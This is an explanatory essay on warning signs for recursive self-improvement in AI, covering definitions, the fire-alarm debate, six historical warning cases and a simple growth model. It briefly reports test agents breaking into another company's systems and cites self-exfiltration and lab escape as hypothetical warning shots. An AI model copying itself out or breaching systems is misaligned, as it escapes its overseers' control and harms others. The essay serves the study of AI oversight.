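# Warning shots for recursive self-improvement in AI, and the measurements that would detect them

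## Recursive self-improvement and the idea of a warning shot

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems then make further improvements better or faster. The worry is that if AI did most of the work of AI research, systems might become far more capable within months, and the people nominally in charge might understand less and less of how it happened.

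A warning shot is an event or finding that is much less harmful than the catastrophe it points to and could change decisions in time. Many dangers have easily imagined warning shots, such as a small leak at a chemical plant or a near miss between two aircraft. A warning shot for RSI is harder to identify because RSI can speed up without hurting anyone and takes place inside a handful of companies.

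### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Developing one starts with ideas, such as a change to the model's internal design, a new source of data or a better training method. Engineers turn an idea into code, and researchers test it on small models because full-sized ones are too expensive to risk on untested ideas. The ideas that work go into the main training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts its data well. More training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the process strengthens whatever led to success. Staff then test the model for ability and dangerous behaviour, and the company decides whether to release it. Computing power, or "compute", limits all of this because experiments and the main run need the same limited supply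 of chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the loop in much the same way and adds that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

AI now helps at nearly every stage, though very unevenly. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It divides the work into engineering (writing code, fixing bugs, keeping experiments running) and research (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, deciding which ideas deserve compute). AI took on engineering first. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. AI models also filter training data and grade other models' answers.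 One employee of a frontier company told the Georgetown workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models.

The evidence on research is more mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents running on Claude worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

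People still matter most in choosing what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked its models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestions. The best model of April 2026 beat the human choice 64% of the time. The company also ran a check on 127 other moments, where the researcher had already chosen well, and the models' suggestions came out ahead only about 20% of the time. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what coding agents produced between January and August 2026.

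### From Good's argument to the laboratories' definitions

The idea of recursive self-improvement is much older than the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician and early computer scientist I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell its makers how to control it. Some quotations of the passage omit this proviso, but Vinge includes it in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*.

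Good thought someone would probably build such a machine in the twentieth century, which was wrong. That error matters less to his argument than his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine that can design a better machine leads to an explosion only if the gain in design ability at each round outpaces the growing difficulty of the next improvement, and Good's short argument does not show that it would. He also began with a machine that beats everyone at everything, so his argument barely covers the long period in which machines do part of the work.

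"Recursive self-improvement" was already an established term in a small circle when *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* was published (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The book's publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced its own Eliezer Yudkowsky as the foremost researcher on the subject. The leading AI companies now use the term too, and its meaning varies. Mint reported in September 2026 that some companies apply it whenever AI feeds back into improving models, while others reserve it for AI that improves models fully autonomously.

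In the weak sense, RSI means that AI systems help people build better AI systems, which in turn help more. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Mint that this has gone on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. OpenAI was using the weak sense when it wrote of "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, a line that *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes.

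Recursive self-improvement, in the strong sense, means that an AI system designs and builds its own successor without humans. Anthropic defines the term this way and adds that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, says that each version of Claude might build the next "without human involvement". The absence of humans distinguishes the strong sense from weaker ones. Elon Musk said in March 2026, according to Mint, that each of his company's Grok models is built by the one before it, but he then explained that the process was not yet fully automated.

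Much of what the companies now aim for falls between the weak and strong senses of RSI. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that would set its own research questions and need less human input (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also has a team named after RSI. *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, an OpenAI job notice, describes the team's task as building systems that "accelerate and ultimately conduct" research. Accelerating research is RSI in the weak sense, while conducting it is close to the strong sense.

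Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" more loosely, for models that keep learning after their training has finished. This is a separate process that could happen without any AI doing AI research.

A useful warning sign would have to appear between RSI in the weak sense and RSI in the strong sense, as evidence that AI help is speeding up progress substantially or that the remaining human contribution is about to become unnecessary. Weak RSI has already begun, so its presence alone cannot serve as a warning, and strong RSI is what people want to be warned about.

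### The fire alarm debate

Much of the AI debate about warnings goes back to Yudkowsky's October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which MIRI announced in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The essay answered people who thought it was too early to work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. They proposed, in effect, to wait for a sign that AGI was near before starting, and Yudkowsky replied that no sign would serve that purpose.

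He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back mainly because they fear looking foolish. He noted that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but argued that it helps by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving.

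Yudkowsky thought that no event in AI would serve the same purpose, partly on historical grounds. In 1901, two years before he helped to build the first aeroplane, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but three years later he oversaw the first one. If leading researchers could not foresee their own breakthroughs, he argued, other people were even less likely to, because the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed project knows, and most people judge by what they know themselves.

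Yudkowsky also argued that every milestone stays open to dispute. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mostly that chess was easier to mechanise than they had thought. He was more impressed when AlphaGo did something similar in the board game Go, but he granted that anyone could argue the same about Go. He called such events "maybe/maybe-not shots across the bow", after the naval practice of firing ahead of a ship to make it stop.

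Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, accepted about half of this but disputed the model of how people escape danger (Grace, 2021). Literal fire alarms often fail to make anyone leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants sitting among actors stay in their seats even though an alarm is also ringing. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, all of them in the restaurant, where customers had been strangely unwilling to leave their meals, though Grace was unsure how far that explains the deaths. She argued that groups more often change their minds through "accumulating evidence and escalating discussion", helped by a few people who speak up early and bear the embarrassment. In her view, being watched slows this process but doesn't stop it, so it makes more sense to look for ways to reduce the social pressure than to despair over a missing alarm.

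Grace and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether collective action needs a single event that everybody recognises. Grace's evidence on alarms is anecdotal, drawn from videos and tweets, and it shows that alarms sometimes fail, not that they do little. On the larger question, events in 2026 seem to fit her view better. Several heads of AI companies called in September for slower progress, as Mint reported, without any agreed milestone to prompt them. Yet the warning signs are still open to dispute. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, described a field still split over whether current systems are pattern-matchers that need human imagination or already have enough ideas to work with. Yudkowsky's account is also compatible with the growing concern, since he allowed that the signs might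 become blatant shortly before the end, which makes his claim hard to test while events are still unfolding.

### Warning shots, indicators, thresholds and accidents

A fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense requires everyone to agree on what it means, while a warning shot does not. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives an example of each. An AI that tries to break out of a laboratory would be a warning shot. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be a fire alarm if people widely agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow, but they never agreed on any such milestone.

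Later writers on AI safety forums have mostly used "warning shot" for misbehaviour, such as a model caught copying itself off its developer's computers. Some would call a warning shot convincing only if it made most policymakers want to stop AI development. Others doubt that anything short of deaths or large economic losses would get attention. Neither condition belongs in the definition. Requiring a warning to succeed would make it impossible to ask why a warning failed, and requiring deaths or economic losses would exclude worrying measurements. A measurement may be the only warning of RSI, so the definition at the start covers findings as well as events and requires only that they *could* change decisions.

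An indicator is a quantity that people follow over time, such as the share of code that AI writes. It becomes a warning only when it moves in a way that somebody has reason to fear. A threshold is a level of a measured quantity at which a developer or a government has said in advance that it will act. Several AI companies have put thresholds for automated research into their safety rules. An accident is unintended harm, which may or may not be a warning of something bigger. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. The incident was a warning about the control of AI agents, and it changed a decision at OpenAI, but it revealed very little about how fast AI was improving AI.

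A leading indicator moves before progress speeds up, while a lagging one moves only afterward. Toner and colleagues regard benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, as potentially leading, because a capability has to exist before anyone can use it. They arrange the tasks of AI research as a ladder that runs from engineering, through conducting experiments and generating ideas, to strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the upper two rungs, and data on those rungs may not appear until shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to get from the first rung to the second, and from the second to the third, as some evidence of when it will reach the last.

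Indicators of how companies use AI, such as spending, hiring and the size of the tasks that staff delegate to it, reflect real work better than benchmarks do, but Toner and colleagues class them as lagging. Hiring could be especially slow, since AI might sideline researchers before companies revised their recruitment plans. Capability comes before use, use before faster research, and faster research before better models, whose test scores come last. The share of research tasks that staff delegate to AI therefore lags behind what AI can do but may still give notice of an acceleration.

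### The five steps of a warning

A warning is useful only if the signal occurs, someone records it, someone interprets it correctly, all this happens early enough for people to act, and the warning changes a decision.

Suppose that every twelve months for several years, a company's researchers have halved the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. The company then gives them a new in-house model that proposes and tests training methods largely by itself, and the next halving takes four months. The pace has tripled, so the signal has occurred. To record it, someone has to keep training models to the same standard and write down the compute used each time, but every team would rather move on to something harder.

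Suppose somebody notices the signal. Over the same months, the company doubled its stock of chips and hired a strong group from a rival, and the head of research credits the new colleagues. To interpret the signal correctly, an analyst has to check which of the improvements the model proposed. A single quick halving could also be luck, so she waits for a second, which arrives on 1 September, and then takes two months to check her work and write it up. Her report is a month early if the company plans to hand the whole design of its next model to AI on 1 December, and a month late if the handover was on 1 October. After reading the report, the board could delay the handover if it hasn't happened yet, tell the government or hire more people to check the model's work. It could also carry on because a competitor is about to release a better product.

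Nearly all the failures look the same from outside the company, because nothing happens. Even if each of the five steps has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have succeeded, the warning works only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A threshold is meant to make the third and fifth steps more reliable by settling what a number means, and what will follow from it, before anyone has a stake in the answer.

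### Why self-improvement is a hard case

In that example, the company's models became cheaper to train, and its customers noticed, at most, a better product. Nobody was hurt or had reason to complain, and there was no accident to investigate, so an analyst had to look for the signal to find it.

What she found would also have pleased most of her colleagues. When OpenAI announced its research intern, it reported that it had met a target on time. It warned in the same document that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. But the company had planned the event as a success, even if an outsider might take it for a warning, and more like it will follow if things go well. To treat such news as a reason to slow down, a firm has to act against its own measure of achievement, and its competitors may treat the same news as a reason to speed up.

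Secrecy is another obstacle, and some of it is routine, since companies often use new models internally before releasing them. Anthropic says that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Toner and colleagues think an enormous acceleration could take place "in secret inside AI companies", with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside them and suddenly have a very large impact. When they wrote in January 2026, outsiders relied almost entirely on the patchy information that companies chose to release. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published much more, but each company still chooses its own measures.

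Even full access might not settle what the evidence means. Toner and colleagues recount that participants at the Georgetown workshop interpreted the same observation differently depending on whether they expected rapid progress or a plateau. Models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Those expecting a plateau thought this suggested limited general intelligence, while those expecting rapid progress blamed clumsy software around the model and expected performance to jump once someone fixed it. Likewise, AI taking over more and more research tasks may be the start of a runaway process, or the easy tasks may simply be going first, with the rest too hard to automate. Anthropic acknowledges that, in a world of full RSI, people may be unable to build the tools needed "to understand which trendline we are actually on".

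## What warnings achieved in other risk debates

Other fields have a longer record of warnings than AI does, and the results vary widely. Governments signed a worldwide treaty on ozone-destroying gases about two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer. NASA found damaged seals on its space shuttles for more than four years but kept launching until a seal failed and seven astronauts died. These two cases and four others show where warnings tend to fail among five steps: occurrence, recording, interpretation, timing and decision.

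### The ozone hole

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In the 1970s, chemists began to suspect that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying it. Models of the time predicted a global loss of only about 1% per decade, according to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018). Natural variation and drifting instruments would hide a change that small for ten years or more.

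The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone from the ground at its Halley station since the 1950s. In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported in *Nature* that early-spring ozone above Halley had fallen by almost 50% in ten years, according to EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer*. Shanklin recalls in UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* that he at first thought the loss was perhaps peculiar to Antarctica and "only of scientific interest".

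NASA had been measuring ozone from its Nimbus-7 satellite since 1978. Its software compared the satellite's signal with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, none of which had less than 200 Dobson units of ozone (a normal value is around 300). The software could not reliably handle much lower values, so it flagged them. The readings stayed in the files, and the NASA team noticed the surge in flags in mid-1984, when it processed the data for October 1983. The usual story is about half right. It says that the software threw away the low readings as errors, and that NASA found them only after the British paper came out, when its scientists went back to the archive.

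The team first suspected the ageing satellite but soon ruled that out. It then looked for ground readings to compare. The only ones available, from the South Pole, looked normal, but they were wrong because someone had read the wrong channels on the instrument. Correct South Pole readings arrived in October 1984 and matched the satellite's. In December the team submitted a summary to a conference scheduled for the following August. The British paper came out after the submission but before the conference.

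Bhartia and McPeters are NASA scientists defending NASA's work, so their account needs some support from another source. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017) supports it in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, which reproduces the summary from December 1984. Farman was more critical, saying in a British Library interview that the software was flagging something like 70% of the October data and nobody was looking. A reader quotes the interview beneath Schmidt's article. Both sides agree that NASA never deleted the readings.

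NASA could have heard from the British much earlier. On 10 October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops centre to report values of around 200 units and ask whether satellites could confirm them. Wallops did not run the satellite instruments, and there is no sign that his letter reached the people who did. They could not have answered that autumn, since their processing ran about nine months behind. Satellites had also occasionally recorded values that low over Antarctica since 1970. Bhartia and McPeters stress that the surprise was the decline over the years, which a single reading could not show.

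Scientists then argued about the cause of the ozone hole. Farman's group blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others proposed changes in air circulation or the solar cycle. The decisive evidence came from research flights in 1987. In September of that year, 28 months after the *Nature* paper, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. It is unclear how much the discovery contributed to the protocol, because governments had agreed on a framework convention in Vienna in March 1985, before the paper appeared. Bhartia and McPeters think the discovery arguably had no direct influence on the signing, but they have no doubt that it helped the public and policymakers accept the cuts that followed.

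### Asteroid surveys after Shoemaker-Levy 9

In March 1993 the astronomers Carolyn Shoemaker, Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy discovered a broken-up comet orbiting Jupiter. According to NASA, calculations showed that the pieces would hit the planet in July 1994, so astronomers had more than a year to prepare. They saw the impacts leave dark scars in Jupiter's atmosphere, some as wide as the Earth.

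Specialists had been worrying about impacts on Earth for over a decade by then. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1981, and a close pass by an asteroid in 1989 led Congress to ask for studies. One of these studies, the Spaceguard report of 1992, proposed six telescopes around the world. Sagan and Ostro (2022), in an article that dates from the 1990s, say the project was expected to cost $300 million and to find more than 95% of the threatening objects within 30 years. They put the risk of a civilisation-disrupting impact in the next century at one in a few thousand.

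In 1994 the science committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA for a plan to catalogue, within ten years, the threatening comets and asteroids wider than one kilometre. The request came after the comet's impact, according to a memorial page on a NASA website for the committee's former chairman, George Brown. The National Research Council's 2009 *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* goes from the Spaceguard report to the request without mentioning the comet. The comet most likely helped advance an effort that was already under way.

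Congress spent very little on the search for near-Earth asteroids and comets. NASA's annual budget for the search was about $1 million in 1997. In 1998 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the kilometre-sized objects within ten years. It provided $1.6 million for the next fiscal year but dropped the item from later bills, so NASA took the money from other programmes. By 2009 NASA had nearly reached the goal anyway. A second goal, set in 2005, was to find 90% of objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. This would have required new telescopes, which neither Congress nor the administration tried to fund. The National Research Council concluded that the existing surveys could not meet the second goal.

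The Council also found that the US government was spending virtually nothing on ways to stop an asteroid. According to a statement published by SpaceRef, protection requires advance notice, a proven ability to deflect the object, and a standing process for deciding to use it. NASA first deliberately changed an asteroid's orbit in September 2022, 28 years after the comet hit Jupiter.

### Three Mile Island and the incident before it

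On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. The operators saw the water level rise in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, and concluded that the reactor had too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling, although the reactor needed more water.

Operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had made the same mistake in September 1977. It did little harm because their reactor was running at only 9% of full power and they blocked off the stuck valve after about 20 minutes. Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission investigated the incident, but neither told other utilities what operators should do. According to the *Report of the President's Commission*, the Kemeny Commission's official inquiry into Three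 Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memorandum 13 months before the accident strongly urging the company to send out clear instructions, but no new instructions followed. The commission found that his warning "fell between the cracks" and could have prevented the accident if the company had heeded it. The same type of valve had stuck open nine times before at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and the company had not told its customers about that either.

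The response to the accident itself was quick. The commission reported in October 1979. Within nine months of the accident, the industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to promote safety and reliability, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The regulator, the NRC, made sweeping changes to operator training, emergency planning and its own oversight, according to its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* lists changes made over the past 45 years, including at least two resident inspectors at each site and a requirement that plants report serious events immediately.

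Both the NRC and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, have an interest in presenting the reforms as a success. American commercial reactors have had no worse accident since Three Mile Island, but severe accidents are so rare that this is weak evidence. The contrast between 1977 and 1979 is more instructive. The 1977 incident at Davis-Besse had already revealed the mistake that operators would make at Three Mile Island, with almost no damage, but a wrecked reactor on the evening news was much harder to ignore. Even then, according to the NRC, the small radioactive releases had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

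### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings at each joint kept the burning gas inside. In 1977 Thiokol, the contractor, ran a pressure test in which the joint opened slightly, although the design assumed it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He wrote two more memos, which his branch chief signed and sent to his superiors in 1978 and 1979, and the official inquiry found no reply to either. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring could not be relied on as a backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so the agency waived them for this joint in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch.

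The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes how NASA and Thiokol came to accept damage that neither had expected. Hot gas first eroded an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. After a flight in February 1984 damaged two rings, Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. A ring had still sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing, so the flights continued. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and the gas reached the ring behind it.

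After engineers discovered this, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint. By NASA's definition, this should have held up launches until someone solved the problem or gave sufficient reason to think it would not recur. Mulloy waived the constraint for all six flights that followed, and senior NASA officials apparently never knew it existed. On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's last launch, the tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry an error, but Thiokol had requested the closure, and its engineer Brian Russell told the commission he did so because he was asked to.

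The night before Challenger's launch, with very cold weather forecast, NASA and Thiokol discussed whether low temperatures made the seals less safe. They looked only at flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern between 53°F and 75°F (12°C and 24°C). Including the undamaged flights shows that damage was more common at low temperatures. It occurred on three of the twenty flights with joints at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. On the morning of 28 January 1986, Challenger's joint was at 31°F, just below freezing. The Rogers Commission found that the people who made the final decision did not know the recent history of the O-rings, and that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the previous night's teleconference.

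The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process behind these decisions the normalisation of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the term describes how departures from a norm become ingrained in an organisation. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how the engineers experienced the danger signs. After a flight with damage, the next would have less or none, so they thought they had fixed the problem. Some damage was so unusual that they did not expect it again. Other damage recurred so often that they came to see it as proof that the machine was working as predicted.

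Vaughan and the commission disagree about how visible the danger was. The commission held that headquarters had seen enough by August 1985 to require corrective action before the next flight. Vaughan argues that the signs looked clear only in retrospect. Many parts of the shuttle had anomalies on every mission, and NASA halted flights for problems it recognised as serious, such as a cracked fuel duct. She puts more weight on what she calls structural secrecy. Senior reviewers relied on information from the engineers whose judgement they were reviewing, so each review confirmed the conclusions of the one before.

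NASA replaced managers and tightened its procedures after the Challenger accident, but in 2003 the shuttle Columbia was lost after insulating foam struck it. Foam strikes were another problem that had recurred for years without stopping flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed both accidents on the failure of NASA's organisational system. This finding supports Vaughan, who worked on the board's staff, but it is not a clean test of her argument because, as she notes, NASA never gave its new safety office the direct authority that the Rogers Commission had recommended.

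### SARS and COVID-19

SARS, a severe disease caused by a new coronavirus, emerged in southern China in November 2002. The Chinese authorities disclosed little at first, and the World Health Organization (WHO) issued a global alert in March 2003. By July, health workers had stopped the outbreak by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. About 8,000 people had fallen ill and nearly 800 had died. In 2005 WHO's member states rewrote the International Health Regulations, which now require them to report events that could become international emergencies.

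Domestic responses varied much more. Taiwan, which SARS had hit hard, built a standing command centre for epidemics and began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day that city announced a cluster of pneumonia cases. It recorded seven deaths from COVID-19 in 2020, though it also had the advantage of being an island. South Korea had seen few cases of SARS, but it reformed its testing system after an outbreak of MERS, a related disease, in 2015. Both countries prepared after outbreaks that hurt them, but such an experience was not always enough to prevent heavy losses later. Canada had the worst SARS outbreak outside Asia and still lost roughly 15,000 people to COVID-19 in 2020.

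SARS was also imperfect preparation for COVID-19. SARS patients were most infectious when they were already visibly ill, so fever checks and isolation worked well, but people with COVID-19 could infect others before they had symptoms.

COVID-19 might in turn have served as a warning about research that makes viruses more dangerous. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that scientists have not settled whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. It argues that even a small chance that it did should have been enough to end the riskiest experiments, but as of August 2025 they continued largely unrestricted worldwide. It calls the research's benefits negligible, which some virologists would dispute. Its observation that the subject has become more politicised since the pandemic is harder to dismiss, and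 it means that a warning can leave people less able to agree than before.

### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Specialists had little reason to be surprised, because both superpowers had announced satellite plans in 1955 and the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957. Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett, the US Navy's head of research, dismissed the satellite as a hunk of iron. The American public was alarmed, because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit might also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. Sputnik gave everyone the same news at the same time, so of the six cases it comes closest to the fire alarm that Yudkowsky thought AI would never have.

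Within a year of Sputnik's launch, Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which put large sums into teaching science, mathematics and languages. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had roughly tripled.

The warning worked very well if the danger was falling behind the Soviet Union in science, but if the danger was nuclear war, it helped to speed up the arms race. American politicians spent the next few years attacking a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, though by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead.

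### The six cases compared

Three Mile Island has two rows in the table because the 1977 incident was a warning of the accident, which was itself a warning to every other plant.

| Warning | Occurred | Recorded | Interpreted correctly | Early enough | Changed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic ozone loss, 1983–85 | Yes | Yes | Slowly; cause in dispute until 1987 | Yes | Yes, but treaty work had already begun |
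| Shoemaker-Levy 9, 1994 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, so far | Partly; surveys funded thinly, deflection much later |
| Davis-Besse, 1977 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by one engineer | Yes, by 18 months | No |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for other reactors | Yes |
| SARS, 2003 | Yes | Late | Partly | Yes, by 16 years | In some countries |
| Shuttle O-ring damage, 1981–86 | Yes | Yes, with gaps | No | Yes, by four years | No |
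| Sputnik, 1957 | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes, towards a race |

People recorded nearly all of these signals, and the problems usually arose afterward. Still, the ozone case shows the value of starting a measurement series before anyone needs it. Scientists could interpret Halley's readings in 1985 because they had decades of earlier readings from the station to compare them with. A second series was nearly as important, and an error in the South Pole data delayed NASA's confirmation by about four months. NASA also had a good data series on its O-rings, but the people deciding whether to launch Challenger looked only at the flights with O-ring problems.

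It also helps if people agree beforehand on how to interpret the numbers. Marshall and Thiokol argued for years about how far the booster joint opened. In August 1985 Thiokol planned a "referee" test that both would accept, but it was not complete by Challenger's last flight. Asteroid researchers were unsure how large an object had to be to threaten civilisation, but they agreed on a threshold. Most estimates started at 1.5 to 2 kilometres, and they chose one kilometre to be safe, which gave Congress a number it could write into law.

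Warnings lead to action more readily when the response is inexpensive and causes little disruption. Congress funded surveys that found most of the large asteroids for a few million dollars a year, but balked at paying for new telescopes to find the smaller ones. Phasing out CFCs affected an industry worth billions, but manufacturers could develop substitutes. Grounding the shuttle would have wrecked NASA's schedule. But the easiest response in any of the six cases would have been to send reactor operators a page of instructions after Davis-Besse, and nobody did. Somebody also has to have the job of passing a warning on, and the reforms after 1979 roughly provided for that.

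### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Every warning in the table left people at least a year to act. AI that is speeding up its own development might leave less. INPO took up to nine months to set up, which is very fast for a new institution. If AI research were running at four times its earlier pace, it would make three years' worth of progress in those nine months.

Ozone is also a physical quantity that British, Japanese and American scientists could measure with their own instruments. The pace of AI research has no agreed unit, and nobody outside the AI companies can measure it independently.

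*Will there be warning shots?* raises the further difficulty that AI companies may not be able to learn from their failures as engineers do. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to wiring and a leaky coolant line and rebuilt the spacecraft. When an AI model misbehaves, the website argues, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. This is a serious problem for warnings about misbehaviour, but it matters less for warnings about the pace of research, because a company could establish that AI had doubled the speed of its research without understanding how the model works. Farman's group similarly showed that ozone was falling before anyone had settled why.

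The website also gives reasons to doubt that a disaster caused by a fairly weak AI would turn people against much stronger ones. Developers could blame the user, or say that a smarter model would have spotted the problem. A measured acceleration is harder to explain away because it is evidence of the very process people fear. But rivals may take it as a reason to hurry, as the United States did with Sputnik, whereas the ozone hole gave no country a reason to make more CFCs.

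### A biased sample

Because these six cases are famous, they are poor guides to how often warnings are right or how often people ignore them. Inquiries start from a disaster and work backwards, so they nearly always find somebody who saw it coming. The Rogers Commission traced the history of the O-rings because they had failed. It had no reason to spend as long on the many other shuttle parts that behaved oddly and did no harm. Vaughan's comparison of Challenger with Columbia has the same limitation, since both flights ended in disaster.

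Successful warnings are hard to see because nobody appoints a commission when an engineer's memo leads to a quiet repair. False alarms also fade from memory, although some are harmful. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped when some recipients developed a rare paralysing illness.

A fairer sample would start with every anomaly an organisation noticed in a given year and track what followed each one. The record of relief valve failures at Babcock & Wilcox plants is close to such a sample, though a very small one. The valves had stuck open nine times without causing a serious accident before the tenth failure, at Three Mile Island.

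## How much warning a self-improvement loop would give

People had at least a year to act after each of the past warnings. Whether a self-improvement loop would give them that long depends largely on how quickly AI software research gets harder as it advances. A simple model can use that rate to estimate the warning time in months.

### The feedback loop as a model

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning everything that makes an AI system good apart from its chips, such as the model's design, the training method and the data. S doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful research, either because they run twice as many AI researchers or because each one gets more done. Let R be cumulative research effort, which is all the work on AI software that anyone has done so far. The model assumes that, in suitable units,

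S = R^r

The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times software quality (S) doubles when cumulative research effort (R) doubles. Doubling the effort makes software four times as good if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as good if r is 0.5.

To double S, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. As long as people do the research, their numbers must keep growing just to hold the pace steady. If AI does all of it, each doubling of S also doubles the research that gets done in a month. The next doubling then involves 2^(1/r) times as much work and twice as many hands, so it takes

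2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. When r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and the doublings get shorter. When r is below 1, they get longer. At exactly r = 1 they all take the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth.

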